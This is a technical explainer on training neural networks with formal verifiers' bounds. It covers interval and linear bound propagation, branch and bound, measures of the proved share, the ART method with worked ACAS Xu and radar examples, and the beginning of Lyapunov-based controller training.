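# Training neural networks on a formal verifier's partial results

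## What a verifier proves, and how the proved share is counted

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into the name of a road sign, or distances and speeds into a steering command. What it computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training repeatedly changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Engineers usually judge the trained network by running it on test inputs, but this doesn't show how it behaves on inputs they haven't tried. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network behaves correctly at every point in a region of inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the input list.

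The proof often succeeds on only part of the region. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, dates the first training methods that run a verifier's calculations inside the training loop to 2018. Researchers have since tried several ways of using partial results to adjust the weights for the parts of the region where the proof fails. It is hard to measure whether this helps, because the proved part can also grow for reasons unrelated to the weights.

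### Specifications and verdicts

No one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verifiers check narrower claims. Each claim, called a specification, pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then meet. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a given photograph of a dog, and the specification would require the network to classify them all as "dog". Albarghouthi gives a much-studied example from work by Guy Katz and colleagues, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores five manoeuvres and recommends the one with the lowest score. If an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Someone who knows aviation has to supply numbers like these, and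 if they are poorly chosen, a proof that the network meets the specification is of little use.

A verifier's run ends in one of three ways. The verifier may prove the specification. It may find a counterexample, a concrete input that meets the input condition but produces an output that breaks the output condition. (For the toy specification "if x is at most 0.1, then x + 1 is at most 1", the input 0.1 is a counterexample because the output is 1.1.) Or it may reach the limit of its time or precision and leave the question undecided.

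Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof can't be checked this way, so its value depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never declares a false specification proved. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement of all formal methods, but add that tools often meet it only for an idealised program, such as one that computes with exact real numbers where the actual program rounds.

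The annual competition for these tools penalises wrong results heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores as 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, none for an undecided instance, and a loss of 150 for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports that a specification holds if the sampled outputs stay within limits; its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Tools with a sound method can also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, against one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

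Rounding makes even the check of a counterexample inexact. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, but the output may miss its condition by up to 0.0001, because two programs that run the same network can produce outputs that differ in the last digits. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns its points but does not count as refuting another tool's proof.

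### Interval propagation

The simplest way to reason about infinitely many inputs at once is to replace every number in the network with an interval. Most networks alternate two kinds of step. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(x) = max(0, x). Albarghouthi gives an interval rule for each. If the inputs xᵢ lie in the intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ], then the sum of wᵢxᵢ lies between

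sum of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)  and  sum of max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum are there because a negative weight swaps the two ends of its interval. With x in [0, 1] and y in [2, 3], for example, 2x − y lies in [0 − 3, 2 − 2] = [−3, 0]. The output of a ReLU never falls as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends, and [−3, 0] becomes [0, 0]. Working through the layers in order gives an interval for each output of the network.

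The procedure is sound because the intervals leaving each layer contain every value the layer can produce from the intervals entering it. The ends of the last interval are therefore guaranteed bounds on the output over the whole region. If they satisfy the output condition, the proof is complete. If they do not, the result is inconclusive, because the last interval may also contain numbers that no input produces.

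The enclosing interval is usually wider than the true range of outputs. Take the network f(x) = relu(x) − x on the region [0, 1]. No input there is negative, so relu(x) equals x and f is 0 everywhere. Interval propagation gives relu(x) the interval [0, 1] and −x the interval [−1, 0], and their sum is [−1, 1]. Reaching the upper end would require relu(x) to be 1 while x was 0. That is impossible, but the rule for sums has to allow for it because intervals don't record which values occur together. The specification "f is at most 0.6" is therefore true but unproved. The outputs between 0.6 and 1 are called spurious violations because the interval allows them but no real input produces them.

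The region can now be split in half. On [0, 0.5] the two intervals are [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], which sum to [−0.5, 0.5]. On [0.5, 1] they are [0.5, 1] and [−1, −0.5], which also sum to [−0.5, 0.5]. Both upper bounds are below 0.6, so the proof succeeds on each half and therefore on the whole region. Splitting a region to tighten the bounds is called refinement. On any piece of width w the interval for f is [−w, w], so proving a limit of 0.1 would take ten pieces. A limit of 0 also holds, but intervals could not prove it however finely the region was split.

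The proved share can rise from none of the region to all of it without any change to the network. To show that training raised the share, a comparison therefore has to use the same verifier with the same budget of time and splits throughout. Otherwise the gain may come from the verifier instead of the training.

### Tighter shapes and branch and bound

A better enclosing shape can also tighten loose bounds, without splitting. A verifier's abstract domain is the kind of shape it uses to enclose all possible values; boxes made of intervals need the least computation. In Albarghouthi's account, the next step up is the zonotope, which writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range over [−1, 1]. On the region [0, 1], the input becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5ε. The ReLU leaves it unchanged, −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε, and their sum is exactly 0. The verifier can therefore prove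 both "at most 0.6" and "at most 0" without a split.

A ReLU is harder to handle when its input can take either sign, because the shape then has to enclose a bent line. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) lists DeepPoly among the tools built on abstract domains and the CROWN family among those built on linear relaxation, but both use much the same method. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through the network, giving each output an upper and a lower bound that are linear in the network's inputs.

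On the wider region [−1, 1], the true outputs of the same f run from 0 to 1, but interval bounds give [−1, 2]. Linear bounds are tighter. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, which makes f at most (1 − x)/2 and so at most 1. A lower line of slope 1 makes f at least 0, so the resulting range is exact. A lower line of slope 0 would have given a lower bound of −1. The α-CROWN version chooses the lower lines' slopes by optimisation.

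Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier bounds the network's output over the region. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the region in two, either by dividing the range of one input or by treating the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately, and bounds each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and continues with the others until it has decided every part or runs out of time. Given unlimited time, splitting on ReLUs decides every specification of this kind, because the network is linear once each ReLU's case is fixed, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. A run that stops early leaves a collection of smaller regions, some proved and some not. Many of the training methods start from this partial result.

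The share of specifications proved depends heavily on the verifier, as the 2026 competition shows, where different tools ran on the same networks. The collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 186 instances, each a network with a property and a time limit. Three tools decided every instance and agreed that 139 specifications hold and 47 do not. SuperSimple, a minimal baseline that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching, proved 54. α,β-CROWN, which uses the same software library for its bounds and adds branch and bound, proved all 139. A reader who saw only "29% proved" and "75% proved" might well think the first result came from an untrained network and the second from a trained one.

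The gap does not isolate the effect of branching, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN includes other improvements. It also varies widely by benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple proved 120 of 150 malware-classification instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On 200 instances with larger image classifiers, they report that SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

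The proved share also depends on the verifier's time limit. To build one benchmark, researchers took six networks trained for easy verification and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They then sorted the properties by how long a verdict took. Every network had properties in each of three groups: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, and 100 to 1,000 seconds. A limit of 10 seconds would have left the second and third groups undecided.

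### Why a bound can steer the weights

Interval propagation uses only additions, multiplications, minima and maxima, each of which has a derivative almost everywhere. The final bound is therefore a function of the weights with a gradient, the list of derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. Albarghouthi treats the interval version of the network as an ordinary network that takes two numbers, a lower and an upper end, wherever the original took one. Standard training software then works on it without changes. The same approach works for zonotopes with more bookkeeping. In his treatment, it does not work for general polyhedra, because computing their bounds calls a separate optimisation program that derivatives cannot pass through.

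Suppose the ReLU in the example has an adjustable weight a, so that f(x) = a·relu(x) − x, with a = 1 at the start. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−1, a]. The derivative of the upper bound with respect to a is 1, so a gradient step to lower the bound reduces a. Once a reaches 0.6, interval arithmetic can prove that f(x) is at most 0.6 on the whole region without splitting it. The network now computes −0.4x on this region instead of 0.

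The network already met the specification on every input, so a search for counterexamples would have found none and given the trainer nothing to act on. Training on the gradient of the bound still changed the network, making it easier to prove correct. Whether that change is an improvement depends on what the network was for. If 0 was the right output everywhere, the change made it less accurate.

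Albarghouthi reports a theorem that two research groups published in 2020 about networks that are robust but that an interval proof fails to show are robust. For any such network, there is another, as similar to it as one likes, for which the interval proof succeeds. One of the groups also found that constructing this second network probably takes effort exponential in the size of the input domain. The theorem leaves open whether gradient steps on a bound, the usual ingredient of a verifier-based loss, will find such a network.

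### Four ways to count

Papers on this subject tend to report the proved share as a single percentage, and the percentage depends on what the authors counted.

In some evaluations, the proved share is a share of properties. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of 3,373 instances, or 59%, and found counterexamples for another 1,182. No verifier could prove those 1,182, and excluding them raises the share to 1,982 of 2,191, or 90%. The 90% figure is fairer for comparing verifiers, but the 59% figure is more useful for judging training, because training is partly meant to remove violations.

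Researchers working on image classifiers mostly count test examples. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test examples that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, such as any change of up to a fixed amount per pixel. The measure requires correctness because a network that gave the same answer to every image would be perfectly robust but nearly useless. It covers only a small region around each test example, not the inputs between those regions.

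When a specification covers one large box, as it does with controllers, researchers can measure the proved share by the number of regions into which the verifier has cut the box or by their volume. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a verifier might cut a box in half and prove one half, then cut the other half into eight equal parts and prove one of them. It has then proved two of nine regions, or 22%. By volume, it has proved 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the box, or 56%. If the verifier had also cut the proved half into eight equal parts, the count would be 9 of 16 regions, which matches the share by volume, though the verifier would have proved nothing more. If the whole box counts as a single property, the proved share is 0 of 1. A count over test inputs could give anything from 0 to 100%, depending on where in the box the inputs fall.

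The share of regions proved is therefore not very informative unless the regions are equal in size or fixed in advance. This is a particular problem for methods that split regions during training, because splitting an unproved region into many parts lowers the share even if the proof gets no worse, and merging parts can raise it.

Volume does not depend on how the input region is split, and a specification can require a condition to hold on a minimum share of it. *PREMAP* (2024) defines a quantitative property by an input set, an output set and a proportion p. The property holds if the network maps at least a fraction p of the input set's volume into the output set. *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, where the first output must be at least as large as the second on 90% of the input box. After splitting the box along one input, the verifier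 proves the condition on 94.3% of the volume, so the property holds.

For such a proof to be sound, the verifier may count only points for which it has proved the property, and it must compute their volume exactly, because an estimate from random samples is not a guarantee. The algorithm in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses sampling only to decide when to run the exact calculation, which takes more computation. It runs that calculation when the estimate reaches the target, and continues refining if the exact volume falls short.

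Measuring the proved share by volume counts every point of the box equally. But a controller may spend nearly all its time in a small part of its possible states, and a proof for 95% of the volume could miss that part. Volume can also make a region seem small when there are many inputs. A region half as wide as the full box in each of ACAS Xu's five inputs takes up only 1/32 of the volume.

### Verdicts between safe and unsafe

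A quantitative property gives a finer result than proved or unproved, because it measures how much of the region is safe. Marzari and colleagues grade the outputs instead. In their example, a robot reads road signs, and for a slightly altered picture of a sign, the verifier computes the interval [1, 3] for the score of "stop" and [2, 4] for the score of "yield". The intervals overlap, so the verifier cannot determine which score is higher, and an ordinary run would split further or end undecided. But if the analyst has grouped "stop" and "yield" beforehand as safety-critical signs, the verifier can return "abstract safe", because either answer is inside the group. The network may confuse the two signs but will not read either as, say, a 50 mph limit. The robot's designers could have it slow down and stop in both cases.

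The hierarchy can have several levels. Marzari and colleagues use it to rank adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer, by the level at which each causes harm. In the worst case, the method takes as much computation as ordinary verification, but it may take less because some regions need no further splitting once a coarser answer is acceptable.

"Abstract safe" is still a proof, but of a weaker specification, and the analyst decides how weak. The authors accept this and regard such judgement as normal in the field. However, a coarser grouping of outputs, like a finer split, can raise the proved share without changing the weights, so comparing a network before and after training has to keep both the split and the grouping fixed.

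## Using the verifier's bound as a loss: abstraction refinement-guided training

In the one-weight example, f(x) = a·relu(x) − x, a few gradient steps on the verifier's bound turned an unproved specification into a proved one. Abstraction refinement-guided training (ART) takes such steps for many regions at once and splits the worst regions during training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) designed it for specifications that cover large parts of the input space. Earlier interval training for image classifiers had dealt with small boxes around single pictures.

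A specification covers infinitely many inputs, so low error on a finite training set cannot prove that a network satisfies it. A verifier's bound covers every input in its region, so if the loss is a sum of such bounds, driving it to zero proves the specification. Engineers then do not have to retrain the network each time a separate verification step fails. Where the proof fails, the bound also gives the trainer a direction in which to adjust the network, even if nobody has found a violation there.

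The verifier's bounds are loose, so training may target violations that no real input produces. ART reduces this problem by splitting regions into smaller ones, which have tighter bounds. This shrinks the spurious part of the loss, so what remains is closer to the network's real errors. Lin and colleagues also tried training on counterexamples, but this left most of the specifications they tested unenforced.

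### From an output condition to a distance

ART measures how badly an output violates the output condition. For a single linear inequality on the outputs, the measure is the distance from the output to the nearest point that satisfies the inequality. If the inequality is y2 ≤ y1, the distance is zero when the output already satisfies it and (y2 − y1)/√2 otherwise. The √2 appears because the shortest path to the line y1 = y2 is diagonal, raising y1 and lowering y2 by the same amount.

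Many output conditions join several inequalities with "and" or "or". ART takes the larger distance for "and" and the smaller for "or":

dist(y, P and Q) = max(dist(y, P), dist(y, Q))

dist(y, P or Q) = min(dist(y, P), dist(y, Q))

The maximum is zero only when both parts hold, and the minimum is zero when at least one does. For "and", the result can be less than the true geometric distance. If both scores must be at most 0, the output (3, 4) is 5 away from the nearest permitted point, but the rule gives 4. The proof still holds because it depends only on where the value is zero.

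*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the aircraft rules in this form. When the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft, and both aircraft are fast, the network must not recommend "clear of conflict", which means carrying on unchanged. At least one of the other four manoeuvres must have a better score, so the condition consists of four inequalities joined by "or", and its distance is the smallest of their four distances. The rule doesn't determine which of the other manoeuvres to recommend. The network has to learn that from labelled examples, so ART keeps an ordinary accuracy loss alongside the new one.

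So far the distance applies to one output. A verifier supplies a shape that encloses every output the network can produce on a region, and the abstract correctness loss is the largest distance over that shape:

L(F, region) = max of dist(p, output condition) over all outputs p in the enclosing shape.

When there are several regions, ART adds up their losses. If the earlier example f(x) = relu(x) − x is required to be at most 0.6, the interval [−1, 1] on the region [0, 1] gives a loss of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. On each half of that region, the interval is [−0.5, 0.5], so the loss is zero.

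### Why a loss of zero is a proof

If the loss, summed over all regions, is zero, then each region's loss is zero, because distances are never negative. The largest distance over each region's enclosing shape is then zero, so every point of the shape meets the output condition. Because the verifier is sound, the shape contains F(x) for every input x in the region, so F(x) meets the condition too. Together the regions cover every input the specification covers, so the network meets the specification.

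The converse does not hold, because a network can meet the specification and still have a positive loss. In the example above, the loss on [0, 1] was 0.4 although the network met the specification at every point. A positive loss can come from a real violation, looseness in the shape, or both, and the loss alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

If the specification demands the strict inequality y2 < y1, a tie violates it but still has distance zero, because there are permitted outputs arbitrarily close to the tied one. The usual remedy is to train with a margin, such as y2 ≤ y1 − 0.001, so that zero loss implies the strict inequality. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues do something similar in their own method for repairing unsafe networks, aiming each unsafe output at a target slightly beyond the boundary. Leino and colleagues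 instead assume that two scores never tie. The aircraft rule above is strict in their formulation, so the problem can arise in practice.

Under this definition, only the unproved regions contribute to the gradient. When the bound on a region meets the condition by some margin, a small change in the weights leaves that region's loss at zero, so its gradient is zero. However, all regions share the same weights, so a step that helps an unproved region can leave a proved one unproved. ART recomputes every region's loss at each iteration, so such a region starts to contribute again.

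Euclidean distance decreases linearly to zero, so the gradient with respect to the output is as large when the violation is 0.01 as when it is 5. With a squared distance, the gradient would shrink as the violation approached zero, and the accuracy loss could keep a region just short of being proved.

### The training loop

The loop takes a network, labelled examples and a starting set of regions, which can be as coarse as one box per specification. Each iteration runs as follows.

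1. Compute the abstract correctness loss, summed over the current regions, and the accuracy loss on the labelled examples. If the first is zero and the second is within a chosen limit, return the network.
2. Add the two losses and move all the weights a small step against the gradient of the sum.
3. Pick the k regions with the largest abstract correctness losses, where k is a number fixed in advance.
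4. In each of these regions, give every input dimension a score: the derivative of the loss with respect to that dimension, multiplied by the region's width in it.
5. Cut the region in half across the dimension with the highest score, replace it by the two halves, and go back to step 1.

The score in step 4 is a rough estimate of how much the loss changes from one side of the region to the other along a given dimension. A dimension scores low if it is wide but hardly affects the loss, or if it has a strong effect but is narrow. Step 3 ranks the regions by losses computed before the weight update, so the loop may split a region that the update has just made provable. This wastes some computation but cannot make the proof wrong, because the halves cover the same inputs as the region they replace.

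The loop is not guaranteed to end. The theorem covers any network that the loop returns, but training can settle at a point where lowering one loss raises the other and some regions remain unproved. Leino and colleagues object that a method of this kind can use up its time budget without producing a safe network to deploy.

### A radar example

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a car's radar that tracks a single object. The inputs are the object's relative speed v, positive when the object is getting closer, and its direction t, an angle in radians. The network gives a score y1 to "report" and y2 to "ignore", and the system takes the action with the higher score. With its starting weights, the network computes

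y1 = relu(v + 0.5t) − relu(v − t)

y2 = 0.5·relu(v + 0.5t) + relu(v − t).

The specification requires the system to report every object in front of the car that is static or approaching. Formally, y1 must be at least y2 for every v in [0, 5] and t in [0.5, 2.5].

The network breaks this rule. At v = 4 and t = 1, the first ReLU outputs 4.5 and the second outputs 3, so y1 is 1.5, y2 is 5.25, and the car ignores an approaching object. The example is small enough to solve exactly. When v is greater than t, y2 − y1 equals 1.5v − 2.25t; otherwise it is negative. The network therefore violates the rule wherever v is greater than 1.5t, which is 55% of the box. Until the weights change, splitting the box can prove the rule on at most the other 45%.

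Interval propagation over the whole box bounds v + 0.5t within [0.25, 6.25] and v − t within [−2.5, 4.5]. The ReLUs leave the first interval unchanged and turn the second into [0, 4.5], so y1 lies in [0.25 − 4.5, 6.25] = [−4.25, 6.25] and y2 in [0.125, 3.125 + 4.5] = [0.125, 7.625]. In the worst corner of the resulting output box, y2 is 7.625 and y1 is −4.25. The gap is 11.875, and the abstract correctness loss is 11.875/√2, about 8.4.

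The worst real violation is smaller, with y2 − y1 equal to 6.375 at v = 5 and t = 0.5. The remaining 5.5 of the gap is spurious and arises because the first ReLU feeds both scores. The lower bound on y1 uses an output of 0.25 from this ReLU, while the upper bound on y2 uses 6.25, and no single input produces both.

Halving the ranges of both v and t gives four quarters. The table lists the largest value of y2 − y1 on each quarter. Dividing these bounds by √2 gives the losses, which run from 3.125/√2 to 9.125/√2.

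| Range of v | Range of t | Interval bound on y2 − y1 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |

On every quarter, the bound exceeds the true maximum by 2.75, half the excess on the full box. For this network, the excess is the region's width in v plus a quarter of its width in t, so it shrinks steadily with further cuts. The true maxima can fall only if the weights change.

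Splitting also changes the direction in which the weights move. The first score is a times the first ReLU's output plus b times the second's, with a = 1 and b = −1 at the start. At the input with the worst real violation, the first ReLU outputs 5.25, so raising a slightly is an effective repair that reduces the violation by 5.25 times the increase. On the undivided box, the bound is computed with an output of 0.25, so the gradient barely changes a and mostly makes other repairs, such as lowering the score for "ignore". On the worst quarter, the output used is 2.75, about halfway to the true value.

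As a simplified case, suppose training has removed the second ReLU from both scores, leaving y1 equal to the first ReLU and y2 equal to c times it. The specification then holds for every c up to 1. To prove the specification with intervals on the undivided box, training has to reduce c to 0.04, because 6.25c must not exceed 0.25. If the box is split finely enough, the proof succeeds at c = 0.5, the starting value. Without splitting, a proof can require far larger changes to the network than the specification does, and those changes may reduce accuracy elsewhere.

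For the full box, √2 times the loss is 2.5v_max − v_min + 0.25t_max − 2.5t_min, where the subscripts mark the upper and lower ends of each interval. The published formula for the score leaves open how to combine an interval's two ends. Adding the sizes of both slopes gives 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 for v and 2.75 × 2 = 5.5 for t, so the first cut would split v's interval.

The four quarters have a combined loss of 24.5/√2, twice that of the undivided box, although no bound got worse. The sum counts each piece separately, so a region that has been cut many times counts for more relative to the accuracy loss, which splitting doesn't change. This may help get the last regions proved, but it also means that a rising total doesn't show that the network is getting worse. Lin and colleagues point out that the terms can have any positive weights without affecting soundness. Weighting each region by its share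 of the volume would bring the quarters' total down to 6.125/√2.

### The two benchmarks

The main test uses ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The original system is a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for many unmanned aircraft, so its developers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds), passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs, and scores five manoeuvres. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for the networks, each of which has to meet some of them. They found that 36 networks broke at least one specification and the other 9 broke none. Yang and colleagues count 35 unsafe networks and attribute the difference to rounding.

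Because the original training data are not public, Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled each with the answer of the network they were about to retrain. Starting from the existing weights, they trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the loop), splitting up to 200 regions in each. They computed the verifier's bounds with DeepPoly, which gives tighter bounds than the intervals in the radar example.

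The second benchmark, Collision Detection, concerns two vehicles driving along curved paths at different speeds. A network takes six values describing their distances, speeds and directions, and predicts whether they will collide. Each of the 500 specifications requires the network to give the same prediction throughout a small box centred on one input. The network that came with the benchmark meets 328 of them. Lin and colleagues trained a different one, with hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 units.

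### Results with and without refinement

Lin and colleagues ran ART on both benchmarks and repeated the training with refinement switched off, so that the bounds always covered undivided regions.

| Networks | Refinement | Proved | Mean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% of networks | 96.10% | 69 s per network* |
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% of networks | 94.45% | 58 s per network* |
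| ACAS Xu, 9 safe | Yes | 100% of networks | 96.25% | 69 s per network* |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe | No | 88.89% of networks | 94.29% | 58 s per network* |
| Collision Detection | Yes | 481 of 500 properties | 96.83% | 583 s |
| Collision Detection | No | 420 of 500 properties | 86.3% | 419 s |

*Average over the ACAS Xu networks.

With refinement, ART produced a provably safe version of every ACAS Xu network. Without it, the success rates correspond to 34 of the 36 unsafe networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones. So training on the bound was enough for most networks here, even with undivided regions. Splitting the regions added the last few proofs and raised mean accuracy by about two points and training time by 20%. The accuracy gain was larger for the worst cases. Among the nine safe networks, the lowest accuracy was 93.82% with refinement and 86.32% without.

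Refinement made more difference on Collision Detection, where 61 more properties were proved and accuracy rose by more than ten points, though training took 39% longer. But the loss did not reach zero. After 100 epochs, training had settled at a local minimum, where small steps no longer reduce the loss, and 19 properties remained unproved. The network may violate some of these properties, while others may hold but have boxes on which the bounds were too loose to prove them.

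The benchmark's own network is a poor baseline for the 481 because it has a different architecture. Lin and colleagues give no result for the 50-128-50 network under ordinary training, so the rise from 328 to 481 cannot all be attributed to ART. The benchmark's network was also more accurate, at 99.87%.

### How much the splitting contributed

ART's distinctive idea is to let training guide how the input space is split, so that the splits and the weight changes each affect the other. The comparison does not isolate this idea, because it tests splitting against no splitting. In the runs with refinement, the program split the input space into as many as 5,000 regions before training, then split it further during training. The runs without refinement did neither, so the whole advantage could come from the initial split. A third set of runs, with the initial regions held fixed throughout training,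 would show what the later splits add.

The count of proved networks may also be an unfair comparison. If the runs without refinement had to prove each specification on its undivided box, as the algorithm implies, their networks were checked with a weaker verifier after training as well as during it. The two unsafe networks they failed to prove might have passed if the boxes had been cut a few thousand times.

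Accuracy does not have this problem because it depends only on the final weights. The ten-point accuracy gain on Collision Detection is therefore better evidence for splitting than the 61 extra properties. It is also consistent with the radar example, where a coarse bound forced larger weight changes than the specification required.

### What the accuracy figures measure

For ACAS Xu, "accuracy" means agreement with the old network, which supplied the labels. Every network therefore scores 100% before retraining, including the 36 unsafe ones. If a test point lies where the old network was unsafe, a correct repair may count as an error. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem, and they ran ART on the nine safe networks, where it does not arise, to measure how much enforcing safety reduces accuracy.

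Those nine networks needed no repair but also lost almost four points. One likely reason is the effect in the one-weight example, where a loose bound led training to change a network that already met its specification. Some of the drift may also come from retraining on 10,000 sampled points, which constrain the network's answers only at those points. Lin and colleagues report no control run on the same points without the abstract correctness loss, so their results don't separate the two causes.

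Leino and colleagues say ART lowers accuracy on this benchmark by nearly six points. The accuracies they give for it, 94.4% and 94.3%, match the runs without refinement to within rounding, but they also credit ART with making all 45 networks safe, which only the runs with refinement achieved. In the runs with refinement, accuracy falls by 3.9 points for the unsafe networks and 3.75 for the safe ones.

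Their own method helps show whether safety has to reduce accuracy here. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a final layer that checks each output as the network runs. If the scores break a specification, the layer reorders them, keeping the original top answer whenever the specification allows. On ACAS Xu, the corrected networks agreed with the originals on every test point, so meeting the specifications did not require any of the changed answers that lowered ART's accuracy on those points.

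The test set partly explains this. The rule about an intruder straight ahead applies within a 300-foot band of distance and within 0.06 radians either side of the nose. Distances in this benchmark extend beyond 55,000 feet and the angle covers a full circle, so at most about one in 10,000 uniformly sampled points meets these two conditions alone. A test set of 5,000 points will often contain none. The accuracy figures mainly describe the network's behaviour where such narrow rules do not apply. They also do not measure how closely it matches the original lookup table that the networks were supposed to imitate.

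The correcting layer also met all 500 Collision Detection specifications, with an accuracy of 99.9%. It adds about half a millisecond per input on that benchmark and a quarter of a millisecond on ACAS Xu, where a prediction can take up to eight times as long as it does without the layer. It handles only specifications about the order of the scores, so it can't enforce the one ACAS Xu rule, out of ten, that limits a score's value. ART covers that rule too and doesn't slow the network's predictions.

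Yang and colleagues argue that training on the bound may damage accuracy, because the errors in an enclosing shape accumulate from layer to layer and, on a large region, the worst case may bear little relation to the network's behaviour. They report that experiments comparing their own method with ART confirm this. Their method computes the exact set of unsafe outputs, which for a ReLU network consists of flat-sided pieces, and adds up the distances from all the corners of those pieces to the permitted outputs. The loss therefore reflects the extent of the unsafe set as well as its worst point. An exact set contains no spurious violations, so a safe network keeps its weights, unlike the nine in Lin and colleagues' test. However, finding the exact unsafe set is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and the method has to repeat the calculation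 after every update of the weights.

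## Splitting the unproved regions of a controller's state space during training

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds, and sends the motors a command that affects the next state. Engineers therefore want a guarantee that the whole sequence of states ends well, for example that the drone returns to a steady hover. A guarantee about single outputs, such as ART's for aircraft advice, doesn't show this. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) applies bound-based training to this problem. Its method, CT-BaB, splits the unproved parts of the state space while the controller trains. The published version, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), also passes the resulting regions to the verifier that makes the final proof.

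### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A proof about infinitely many steps can rest on a property of one step. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like an energy, that is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. Let x be the current state and x′ the state one time step later. If

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for a fixed κ between 0 and 1, then V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, and the system approaches the target.

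Motors have limited force, so the condition often fails far from the target. CT-BaB requires it only where V(x) is below a threshold ρ, set to 1 in training. The states below the threshold form the region of attraction, from which the system provably settles at the target. The next state must also lie inside the box of states that the verifier examines. Each step from inside the region then leads to another state inside it with a lower V.

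Suppose the state is a single number x between −2 and 2, and the target is 0. Without control, each step multiplies x by 1.5. The controller subtracts x, but the motor limits this change to at most 0.5 in either direction. When x is within 0.5 of the target, the next state is 0.5x. For larger positive x, it is 1.5x − 0.5, which is smaller than x only when x is below 1. By symmetry, the system settles at 0 from every state between −1 and 1 and from no others.

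With V(x) = c·|x| and κ = 0.1, the required decrease holds up to a distance of 5/6, or about 0.83, from the target. With c = 1.2, V reaches the threshold at that distance, so the proved region of attraction runs from −0.83 to 0.83. With c = 1, the claimed region would run from −1 to 1, and the condition would fail near both ends. From 0.9, for instance, the system moves to 0.85 and eventually settles, but at first it approaches the target more slowly than the condition requires.

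The choice of κ affects how strong the proof's guarantee is. In the 2024 version, Shi and colleagues use 0.001 for their two simplest systems. At that rate, the proof guarantees a tenfold drop in V only after about 2,300 steps, or nearly two minutes at 0.05 seconds per step, though the controller may reduce V much faster. For a quadrotor drone, they set κ to 0. The inequality then guarantees only that V never rises, which keeps the drone inside the region but does not by itself prove that it settles.

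### The violation function and its bound

CT-BaB trains V together with the controller. The formula for V makes it 0 at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so training only has to ensure that V decreases along the system's trajectories. V contains a small neural network for some systems and is a quadratic function with trainable coefficients for others.

A single function g measures how badly a state violates the specification:

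g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), relu(V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + E(x′) }.

Here E(x′) is the total amount by which the coordinates of the next state exceed the limits of the box. The specification holds at x when g(x) is at most 0. The minimum stands for "or", as in ART's distance, so the specification holds if x lies outside the claimed region of attraction, which makes the first entry zero or negative, or if V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box, which makes the second entry zero. In the example with c = 1 and x = 0.9, the first entry is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, so g is 0.04.

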